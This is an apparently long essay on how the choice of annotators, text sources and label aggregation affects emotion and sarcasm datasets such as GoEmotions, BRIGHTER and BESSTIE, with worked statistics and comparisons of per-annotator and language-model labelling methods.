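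The type of text and the number of annotators both affect this result, so it doesn't show that English speakers have mixed feelings and Mozambicans don't. A headline gives a reader less information than a sentence from a personal story. BRIGHTER, like SemEval-2025 Task 11, assigns an emotion when it gets at least two votes and its average strength is above 0.5. With three annotators, at least two-thirds of them must see the emotion. With 30 annotators, ten who rate its strength as 2 are enough, since the average is then 20/30, or about 0.67.

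The English part still depends on Reddit. Some of its texts are personal stories from AskReddit, a forum where people answer one another's questions, and the rest come from a 2024 dataset about how people describe emotions through the body, as in "my heart skipped a beat". The 122 annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the paper doesn't give their nationality. The German texts come from forums, including one about relationships, one for pregnant women and one about depression. The choice of forums affects which emotions are common in the German data, however carefully the annotators work.

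BRIGHTER excludes texts with excessive swearing in every language, which skews all of its data in the same way. A classifier trained on it may therefore be trained on as little friendly swearing as one that uses GoEmotions.

The source of the texts can also make software look better in one language than in another. Muhammad and colleagues tested five large language models from 2025 or earlier, and the best F1 scores were 80 out of 100 for Hindi, 66 for English and 27 for Yoruba. They attribute the good Hindi results to most of the test texts having a single emotion. People had also written the Hindi sentences to express emotions, which probably helped, since such sentences should be clearer than most online posts. The higher Hindi score is therefore poor evidence that the models understood emotions better in Hindi than in English.

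BRIGHTER also includes tests without retraining. RemBERT, a multilingual language model, reached an F1 of 71 on the English texts after training on English examples, but 38 after training on the other Germanic languages in the collection. For German, its F1 fell from 64 to 47. Part of the drop must come from the change of language. The rest could come from the habits of each language's annotators or from differences in the sources. The Afrikaans texts, for example, are sentences from speeches.

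### BESSTIE: reviews and Reddit comments

BESSTIE avoids some of these problems by collecting from the same two websites for each country. It covers sentiment and sarcasm in Australian, Indian and British English, not separate emotions such as fear or joy. Srirag and colleagues took reviews of restaurants, shops and other businesses from Google Places, and comments from ten subreddits such as "melbourne", "IndiaSpeaks" and "GreatBritishMemes". They excluded reviews of tourist attractions because visitors from other countries might have written them.

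One native speaker of each variety labelled both the reviews and the Reddit comments, so a difference between the two sites within a country can't come from a change of annotator.

| Variety | Positive reviews | Positive Reddit comments | Sarcastic reviews | Sarcastic Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 73% | 32% | 7% | 42% |
| Indian | 75% | 25% | 1% | 13% |
| British | 75% | 12% | 0% | 22% |

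The Reddit comments are more negative and much more sarcastic than the reviews in all three countries. Some of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the texts. They kept only reviews with two or four stars, because those with one or five were too easy for software to classify. People give four stars more often than two, so most of the remaining reviews are positive. In an earlier pilot by Srirag and colleagues, 76% of the Australian reviews with two or four stars had four, close to the 73% that the annotator later judged positive in BESSTIE. The subreddits also include some about politics, gossip and memes, where sarcasm is presumably more common than in one about gardening. Still, the difference in sarcasm is so large that an annotator from any country would need different skills for the two sites.

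BESSTIE contains both reviews and Reddit comments, but sarcasm was so rare in the reviews that the researchers trained and tested their sarcasm classifiers only on the Reddit comments.

Srirag and colleagues trained nine language models on each variety and tested them on the same variety. The table gives average F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Variety | Sentiment in reviews | Sentiment on Reddit | Sarcasm on Reddit |
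|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Indian | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| British | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The researchers conclude that models do better on reviews than on Reddit comments, which is true on average but not for Indian English. They also conclude that models do worse on Indian English, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the source. The gap between Australian and Indian English is 30 points for reviews and 9 for sentiment on Reddit, so testing only on Reddit would make the problem look much smaller than testing only on reviews.

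Part of the 30-point gap may have little to do with Indian English. Before hiring annotators, the researchers trained one small model, DistilBERT, to predict whether a reviewer had given two stars or four. It scored 0.79 for Australia and 0.76 for India, a gap of 3 points. In the earlier pilot, which used three small models and the same kind of labels, the gap was about 6 points. The gap was 30 points when one annotator per country supplied the labels and the researchers averaged the scores of nine models.

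The annotators could be responsible, if the Indian annotator's labels were harder to learn. However, when a second annotator checked 50 texts for each variety, agreement on sentiment was slightly better for Indian English (a kappa of 0.65) than for Australian English (0.61). The choice of models may matter more. One of the nine, Qwen, averaged only 0.45 on the reviews, about what it would have scored by calling all of them positive. One model out of nine can shift an average by at most 11 points, so a single failure can't explain everything, but several models may have done badly on the Indian reviews.

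The researchers also looked for features of each dialect in texts that Mistral, the best model on reviews, had misclassified. They found 97 features in 90 Indian texts, compared with 9 in 70 Australian texts and 7 in 53 British ones. They take this as a sign that regional features contribute to the model's errors. But they didn't count the features in texts that Mistral had classified correctly. If the correctly classified Indian texts also contain about one feature each, the features may not have caused the errors.

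Srirag and colleagues also trained Mistral on one variety and tested it on the other two without retraining, which is closer to what happens when a developer uses a classifier in another country. It detected sentiment about as well as before, but its sarcasm scores fell noticeably. Data from one country may therefore be good enough for detecting plain praise and complaints in another. Sarcasm seems to depend more on local knowledge, or on the habits of the one person who labelled it in each country.

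### What Reddit datasets disclose about their annotators

The table compares GoEmotions with later datasets that use Reddit texts for emotions or related judgments. It includes the irony dataset EPIC.

| Dataset | Source | Annotators | What is disclosed about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 58,009 comments from 482 subreddits | 82 | Native English speakers from India |
| BRIGHTER, English | 5,651 texts, including AskReddit stories | 122 | Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
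| BRIGHTER, German | 5,407 texts from nine subreddits | 10 | Fluent speakers |
| BRIGHTER, Romanian | 2,483 texts from one subreddit, YouTube and Twitter | 8 | Fluent speakers |
| BESSTIE | 6,332 comments from ten subreddits and 6,270 Google reviews | 3, plus 3 for checking | Native speakers of each variety; two of the main three were among the paper's authors |
| EPIC | 3,000 replies, half from Reddit and half from Twitter | 74 | Nationality, age, gender, ethnicity, student status and employment |

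The newer datasets don't consistently disclose more than GoEmotions did. The English part of BRIGHTER gives less information about its annotators, because they were Mechanical Turk workers, who may live in many countries. BRIGHTER does release each annotator's labels, so researchers can at least study individual habits. None of the dataset descriptions mentions whether the annotators used Reddit, which could matter as much as their nationality when they label a comment about someone's cake day.

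Even "native speaker" can be less informative than it sounds. Srirag and colleagues asked an Indian and a British annotator to guess which variety of English each of 300 BESSTIE texts was written in. Their guesses agreed only weakly (kappa 0.26), and they had particular trouble telling Australian from British English. Any native speaker of English could probably label many short texts, but nobody knows in advance which texts need a local reader.

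### When each source has its own annotators

When different people label each source, a difference in the labels may come from the annotators rather than the texts. In Öhman and Koufakou's comparison, for example, a model predicted fear far more often when it imitated BRIGHTER than when it imitated GoEmotions. The annotators may be the cause, since Indians labelled GoEmotions and Mechanical Turk workers labelled BRIGHTER. The source may also be the cause, because BRIGHTER's texts come from AskReddit, where people often answer questions with dramatic stories that contain more fear than most short comments. That alone may have led the model to predict fear more often for BRIGHTER.

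The instructions also differed. GoEmotions steered unsure annotators towards neutral, while BRIGHTER told annotators that they could often infer emotions a text didn't state, and counted being wary or apprehensive as fear.

Comparisons between countries in BESSTIE have the same problem. The Australian annotator found sarcasm in 42% of the Australian Reddit comments, and the Indian annotator found it in 13% of the Indian ones. Australians may be more sarcastic on Reddit, the Australian forums may attract more sarcasm, or the Australian annotator may have been more likely to see sarcasm in a given comment.

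An invented example shows why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Pool A labels Reddit comments and finds annoyance in 30% of them. Pool B labels reviews and finds it in 15%. At least three explanations fit these figures, and they differ only in what would happen if the pools swapped texts:

| Explanation | Pool A, Reddit | Pool A, reviews | Pool B, Reddit | Pool B, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
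| Reddit comments express more annoyance | 30% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Pool A sees more annoyance in everything | 30% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Pool A mistakes Reddit slang for annoyance | 30% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The developer has only the figures in the first and last columns, and these figures are the same in every row. Labelling another 100,000 texts the same way would make those two figures more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

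The remedy is to have both pools label some of the same texts from both sources. The developer could choose 400 Reddit comments and 400 reviews at random, mix them and give them to both pools with the same instructions. If three people from each pool label every text, and the pools' majority votes differ on a fifth of the texts, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for the difference between the pools on each source, and about 6 points for the difference between the sources within one pool. Both margins are small enough for the developer to detect the 15-point differences in the table.

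Each pool would have labelled its own source anyway, so the only extra work is for pool A to label 400 reviews and pool B to label 400 comments. At three labels per text, this adds 2,400 labels, about 1% of the number in GoEmotions.

Each pool should still include several dozen people, or the result will mostly reflect a few individuals. Choosing texts on the same subject would help too, since reviews are mostly about businesses and Reddit comments can be about anything. For example, the developer could compare restaurant reviews from Melbourne with comments from the city's subreddit about restaurants.

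Giving the same texts to different annotator pools works less well when one pool lacks the knowledge to understand them. If BESSTIE's Indian annotator labelled the Australian comments and found sarcasm in only 20%, the Australian annotator might have labelled sincere comments as sarcastic, or the Indian annotator might have missed local jokes. Several more Australians would have to label the same comments to determine which explanation was right.

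## Changing who labels and how labels are combined

A developer who doesn't want to depend on one country's readings can hire annotators from several, as was done for the irony dataset EPIC. Wages needn't be a great obstacle. At the 25 seconds per comment and $11.60 an hour in Niu and colleagues' experiments, repeating all 211,225 annotations in GoEmotions would take about 1,470 hours and cost about $17,000. Finding annotators can be harder, since nobody living in India could be found on the crowdwork site used for EPIC.

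### Why a mixed pool isn't enough

A mixed pool changes little if the majority still decides each label. Suppose that a fifth of a pool reads an invented comment as affectionate, and everyone else reads it as annoyed. Three randomly chosen annotators label it. The chance that affection gets at least two votes is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10%. The other 90% of the time, the final label is the same as if the developer had never hired the smaller group.

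Making sure that each comment has exactly one annotator from the smaller group would be worse. Affection would then get one vote out of three every time, and would never win. Collecting more votes helps only under some rules:

| Annotators per comment | Affection gets more than half the votes | Affection gets at least two votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 6% | 26% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 83% |

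GoEmotions uses the rule in the last column, which preserves more minority readings because a comment can keep two labels. But it also keeps more mistakes. If each of 15 annotators wrongly ticks a given emotion on 3% of comments, that emotion will get at least two votes on about 7% of comments.

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, looked for this effect in real data, including GoEmotions. They compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels for the same comments. For disgust, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators, so the majority label poorly represents the judgements of nearly a third of them. For joy, most annotators agreed with the majority to a similar degree.

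Some of those 27 people may have been careless, or have labelled too little for a reliable kappa. On the other hand, each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority, which raises everyone's score. The result shows that aggregation drops some people's readings, but not whether those readings were worth keeping.

The same paper tested for differences between groups in a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and politics weren't significant. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group (about 0.26). The test also appears to have used about 2,390 scores, more than there were annotators, so the gap may be less certain than the p-value suggests.

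A majority vote favours whichever group is largest in the annotator pool, and the developer decides which group that is. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective, but this can't have happened in GoEmotions, where every annotator was Indian.

### Matching annotators to writers

Another approach is to give each text to annotators who share the writer's background, so that the relevant group isn't outvoted. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) mentions an early example, in which crowdworkers labelled tweets by people from the same places as themselves. There is modest evidence that this matching helps with emotion labelling. In-group annotators were only slightly better than outsiders at identifying the emotions that American writers reported,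 though African American annotators agreed with one another about anger in tweets much more than outsiders did.

The main difficulty on Reddit is that developers don't know who wrote a comment. EPIC's team guessed each commenter's country from the subreddit, as Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*. That seems reasonable for r/ireland, but the team also treated r/AskReddit as American, even though people from all over the world post there.

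Software can predict a writer's dialect from the text, but if the dialect is rare, many of the comments it selects will not be in that dialect. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments are in a certain dialect, and that the software finds 90% of them but also wrongly selects 10% of the rest. It will select 45 comments in the dialect and 95 others. The annotators who speak the dialect, who may be hard to recruit, would spend about two-thirds of their time on comments that anyone could have labelled.

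Matching annotators to forums might work better. A developer could ask annotators which subreddits they read and send the bodybuilding comments to people who lift weights, whatever their nationality. This would help with jargon and running jokes, but it would be risky for forums whose members are hostile to outsiders, because regular readers might label an insult as amusement.

### Asking the writers

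Researchers can collect self-reported emotion by asking people to label their own old posts, as Li and colleagues did. They can also use labels that writers add when they post, such as the emotion categories on the app Vent or the hashtag "#sarcasm", or ask people to write something new and label it straight away.

The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), takes the last approach. Participants wrote about 7,000 replies to imagined situations and rated how sarcastic their own replies were, from 1 to 6. Four to six other people then rated each reply. In one situation, a man says "hi!" and the participant answers "hi". The other people's ratings of this reply ranged from 1 to 3, and only the participant could say whether it was meant sarcastically.

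Collecting writers' labels for existing posts is slow. Li and colleagues got about six posts from each participant, so at that rate a dataset the size of GoEmotions would need nearly 10,000 writers. People who agree to share their posts may also differ from those who don't. Researchers could try to contact the people who wrote the GoEmotions comments, since the released files include usernames, but every comment is now more than seven years old, and few people will remember what they felt at the time.

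Writers' labels are also the wrong target for some products. Software that warns people when an email sounds angry should predict how readers will take it, even if the writer was calm. For a therapeutic chatbot, the writer's account of their feelings matters more.

### Showing the conversation

Showing annotators the subreddit and the parent comment would be the easiest change to GoEmotions, because the released files identify both. EPIC's annotators already saw each reply with the post it answered. Earlier experiments suggest that context changes people's labels, but nobody seems to have tested whether real Reddit threads improve the labels in GoEmotions. If reading the thread tripled the time per comment, the $17,000 relabelling would cost about $51,000. Some parent comments will also no longer be available.

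The classifier would need the context too. Suppose annotators correctly label "My man!" as gratitude in one thread and admiration in another. A classifier given only those two words cannot learn why the labels differ. Showing annotators the thread therefore helps a developer less if the product will process isolated sentences than if it can process whole conversations.

### Describing the annotators

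A data statement is a standard description of a dataset that helps people judge where they can safely use it. Bender and Friedman proposed a long version for the paper that introduces a dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words for later papers that use it. The long version covers why the developers chose the texts, their language variety, who wrote them, who labelled them, and the setting in which people wrote or spoke. The description of annotators includes their age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training.

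GoEmotions fully answers only one of those six questions, the one about native language. Even complete answers to all six would have left out annotators' nationality and whether they know Reddit, both of which matter for Reddit comments. A developer who wanted to anticipate trouble with "cake day" or "KAMALA 2020!!!!!!" would have to add questions about both.

A data statement can also be useful when it discloses that information is missing. The data statement in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports that the annotators were adults based in the UK and that the researchers recorded no other demographic information, so readers know there is no more to request.

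Most researchers still report little about annotators' suitability. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract what 1,603 papers from major language-technology venues disclosed about 2,667 annotation tasks. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90% of tasks, but reported language proficiency for only 24% and training for 19%. GoEmotions is better documented than most datasets on language proficiency, since its paper describes its annotators as native speakers.

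The true rates may be even lower, because the search favoured papers that mention annotation in their title or abstract. The audit also used a lenient standard for proficiency, counting annotators as native speakers if a paper gave only their ethnicity and that ethnicity matched the language. Since 2022, a leading group of conferences has used a checklist to ask authors about annotation, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that it produced a substantial immediate improvement.

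Describing annotators can expose them, however. Suppose the GoEmotions files listed each annotator's age group (out of five), gender (out of two) and region of India (out of eight). If the 82 annotators were spread at random over the 80 possible combinations, about 30 of them would have a combination that no one else had. A former colleague could then find one of these people's labels, including thousands of judgments about comments on politics, sex and religion.

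The risk is greatest for people in small groups. The sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues studied has two Middle Eastern annotators and one non-binary annotator. Bender and Friedman suggest giving ranges instead of exact values and asking annotators for permission to publish. Kunilovskaya and colleagues add that reporting rules shouldn't push researchers to collect sensitive data they don't need.

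A developer can also publish a demographic summary of the whole annotator pool without linking traits to individual labels. This protects annotators' privacy well, but it prevents anyone outside the project from testing whether, for example, older annotators labelled more comments as annoyed. Sharing the linked data only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone would be a reasonable compromise.

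### Predicting each annotator's labels

Datasets that keep each person's labels allow a developer to put off combining them. *Dealing with Disagreements*, by the same three researchers who measured how aggregation drops readings, does this with a model that predicts every annotator separately:

1. A text encoder, in this case BERT, turns a comment into a list of 768 numbers. All the annotators share this encoder.
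2. Each annotator has a small output layer of their own, which turns those numbers into the probability that this person would choose a given emotion.
3. In training, the software compares predictions with real labels only for the people who labelled the comment. If three people did, the other 79 output layers learn nothing directly from it, though they benefit when the shared encoder improves.
4. For a new comment, all 82 output layers make a prediction, and the software combines them at the end, usually by majority vote.

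If h is the encoder's list of numbers, the prediction for annotator j is

pⱼ = softmax(Wⱼh + bⱼ)

where Wⱼ and bⱼ belong to that annotator alone, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An ordinary classifier has only one W and one b. If one person in three always reads friendly swearing as joy, an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels never sees that reading, while this model can learn it as that person's habit.

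The researchers tested the model on six GoEmotions emotions, scoring how well its combined answer matched the annotators' majority label. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Emotion | All 82 annotators: ordinary | All 82: per-annotator | 53 busiest: ordinary | 53 busiest: per-annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 40.4 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 42.8 |
| Disgust | 38.8 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 35.8 |
| Fear | 59.0 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
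| Joy | 47.8 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
| Sadness | 49.2 | 50.4 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Surprise | 41.0 | 39.0 | 39.4 | 40.2 |
| Average | 46.0 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

With all 82 annotators, the per-annotator model is slightly worse on average. Of these annotators, 29 had given fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and six of those had given fewer than 100. Annotators chose fear on about 1.6% of comments, so 100 labels would contain one or two examples of it. Without those 29 people, the two models perform about the same, but excluding a third of the annotators is awkward for a method meant to preserve minority views.

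The per-annotator model has a clearer advantage in predicting when people will disagree. If a share s of the output layers predict anger, the model's uncertainty is s(1 − s), which is highest when the layers split evenly. For nearly every emotion, this measure matched the annotators' actual disagreement better than two standard measures of a classifier's confidence. A moderation system could use it to send divisive comments to a human reviewer.

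Mokhberian and colleagues tried to address the problem of annotators who gave few labels. Their model has a single output layer and represents each annotator as a list of numbers, which it adds to the list for the text, so someone with 20 labels needs only a small adjustment to a shared classifier. When every annotator counted equally, the model predicted individual labels better than an ordinary classifier on all three datasets tested, though only by about one point of F1 on EPIC. The version with separate output layers did worse than the ordinary classifier on all three.

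These gains are small partly because annotators agree on many texts. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025) point out in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* that when most annotators agree, a model that always predicts the majority label has an easier task and can beat one trained to learn each annotator's habits.

A simpler method ignores who gave each label and trains on the shares of votes. If two of five annotators choose approval, the training target for approval is 40%. *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method matched the spread of human answers better than majority-vote training on four tasks, including hate speech and irony. With one model, it also raised F1 for hate speech from about 49 to 72. But the classifier that scored 49 had hardly learned the task, since labelling every post as harmless would score almost as well.

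Weerasooriya and colleagues consider three to ten annotators per text too few to represent a population, so their software groups similar texts and combines the labels within each group. For a sample of GoEmotions, the best grouping used only the labels, not the words in the texts. This may give a better estimate of how more people from the same annotator pool would have voted, but it does not change the makeup of that pool.

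That limit applies to every method that relies only on the existing GoEmotions labels. If five of the 82 annotators understood a piece of slang, a developer who could identify them could give their predictions more weight, but if none did, there is no correct prediction to favor. Adding nationality to the model wouldn't help, because it is the same for every annotator in the data, so the model can't learn how an American's labels would differ. The developer would need several dozen Americans to label some of the same comments.

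### Whose labels can such models predict?

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, organised by Leonardelli and colleagues, tested many of these ideas side by side. Teams were asked to predict both the spread of labels on a text and each annotator's label. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for some or all of four datasets, including the nine-language irony collection from Reddit and Twitter.

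The winning team gave a language model as many examples as possible of an annotator's earlier labels, then asked it to label a new text as that person would. The examples greatly improved its predictions, while adding the annotator's demographics made almost no difference. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model, but when predicting individuals' irony labels, that model still did no better than always guessing the most common label.

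On irony, even the winner did only slightly better than guessing the most common label, getting 28.9% of individual labels wrong compared with 31.6%. No other team did significantly better than guessing. Teams did much better on two datasets with only four annotators each, but the best systems there also used the annotators' written explanations, which a developer wouldn't have for a new comment. Because every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, the competition doesn't show whether a model could predict how a new person would label a text, let alone someone from another country.

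The October 2026 study by Lowmanstone and colleagues found that such algorithms do worse on people who often disagree with others. On a scale from 1 to 5, the mean squared error was about 0.4 higher for an annotator whose rate of disagreement was one standard deviation above average. The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference. That result may not apply to GoEmotions, where people with few labels do cause trouble, because the study left out that dataset, whose labels aren't ratings on a scale. Every rating a person gives on a scale is useful, but someone who has labelled 100 comments with emotions may have chosen fear only once.

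The study can't show whether these annotators are hard to predict because they hold unusual views or because they click at random, since both kinds of annotator disagree with everyone else. If unusual views are the main reason, these methods poorly predict the labels of the people they were designed to include.

### Language models as annotators

A developer can also cheaply replace the crowd with a language model. GPT models labelled *MELT* (2025), a dataset of emotional speech, for $10 or less. The paper cites a study in which ChatGPT beat crowdworkers by about 25 percentage points on text-labelling tasks.

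Models also do well at labelling emotion. *SEER* (2025) tests whether they can find the words in a text that show an emotion. Many models beat the average crowdworker, but only one beat the best of three workers, slightly and on only one of the two tasks. The second comparison is demanding because the researchers picked the best worker separately for each text. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowdworkers agreed only weakly with experts about how empathic messages were (a median weighted kappa of 0.33) and gave higher ratings than the experts or the models.

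Whether a model labels better than a crowd depends on who sets the standard. Experts set it in these two studies, while Li and colleagues compared models with the writers, and Niu and colleagues asked Americans which label they preferred. None of these results shows that a model labels a comment the way Indian, Nigerian or older readers would. Asking one model for 82 answers is also not equivalent to asking 82 people, because the answers all come from the same training. Inoshita and colleagues found that the spread of such answers differs from that of human labels.

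Some researchers try to vary the answers by telling a model to respond as, for example, a woman over 50. Mehrotra and colleagues tested such prompts on the offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments, to see whether a model could estimate the average rating each age group would give. They also tried combining the model's ratings with a small number of human ones. In its simplest form, the correction is

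group average = model's average on all texts + average of (human − model) on the texts people rated

Suppose a model's ratings of 10,000 comments average 2.4. People over 50 also rated 100 of those comments, and their ratings average 1.8, while the model's ratings of the same 100 average 2.5. Subtracting the 0.7 difference from 2.4 gives a corrected estimate of 1.7 for that group's average across all 10,000 comments.

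The researchers' own version learns which groups the model misjudges and collects more human ratings from them, instead of choosing ratings at random. The table shows results for GPT-5.2 over 20 trials. The last column shows how often the method's margin of error included the group's real average; the target is at least 90%.

| Method | Average error, all age groups (points) | Average error, ages 50 and over (points) | Margin of error was right |
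|---|---|---|---|
| Model told to answer as the group | over 19 | 28.4 | 13% |
| Model given a few example labels | 14.2 | over 24 | 53% |
| Model plus random human ratings | 3.9 | 5.6 | 95% |
| Model plus targeted human ratings | 6.0 | 5.2 | 95% |

Demographic prompts did badly, but a few dozen human ratings per group corrected most of the error. Targeting helped the oldest group only slightly and made the average across groups worse, so random sampling looks like the better default here. The main comparison doesn't include the human ratings on their own, so it is unclear how much the model contributed. Newer models may need less correction than GPT-5.2.

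This method estimates a group's average over many texts, so it could show that Americans see less anger than Indians do in a set of Reddit comments. It doesn't give each comment the corrected label that a developer needs to train a classifier.

### Can a label still be wrong?

Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep annotators' differing judgments in datasets and model them. One objection is that this leaves no standard for calling a label wrong. If every annotator's reading counts, then labelling "These 2 are repulsive little kids" as "approval" is just another perspective. A developer who accepts that has no reason to check annotators' work and can describe careless labelling as diversity.

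Some perspectivist claims are open to this objection. Pei and Jurgens write that on more subjective tasks, differences between annotators of different backgrounds "are not mistakes but rather valid differences in views". They found that the groups differ, but they didn't ask annotators to explain or reconsider their ratings, so some of the differences could still come from misunderstanding.

A dataset can keep a label without accepting it as correct. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested labels for sentence pairs by checking whether annotators would withdraw their own, which provides a standard without requiring everyone to agree. The person who chose approval for the repulsive children would presumably withdraw it at once, but someone who chose relief for "Good because I've been waiting since September!" probably wouldn't. The test also needs annotator-level labels, because annotators have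 to reconsider their own choices.

The test is expensive, though. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had all four annotators judge every reason, so checking 1,933 labels took 7,732 judgments. A developer could save money by checking a sample and asking each annotator only about their own labels. The test also fails if annotators defend a misreading out of pride, or if nobody on the project knows the slang well enough to explain it.

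A developer can instead set the standard in advance. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms* distinguishes descriptive labelling, in which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive labelling, in which they consistently apply one view. A prescriptive guide could require annotators to label friendly swearing by the mood behind it. Anger would then be the wrong label for "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO" after a win, whatever the annotator's nationality. The drawback is that whoever writes the guide makes the contestable decisions for everyone.

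GoEmotions falls between the two. It gave annotators definitions and examples but no rules for swearing or sarcasm, then combined their answers as if they had all applied the same standard. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. That would probably raise test scores, but scores would also rise if the guidelines led all the annotators to make the same misreading.

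A developer who takes a perspectivist approach still has to decide when a moderation filter should flag a comment, but can choose the rule for each use after seeing how people disagreed. A filter that deletes comments might act only if 80% of the predicted annotators see anger, while one that sends comments to a moderator might need only 30%. If half the predicted annotators see anger in friendly swearing, the first filter will leave the comment alone and the second will send it to a moderator, who can read the thread.
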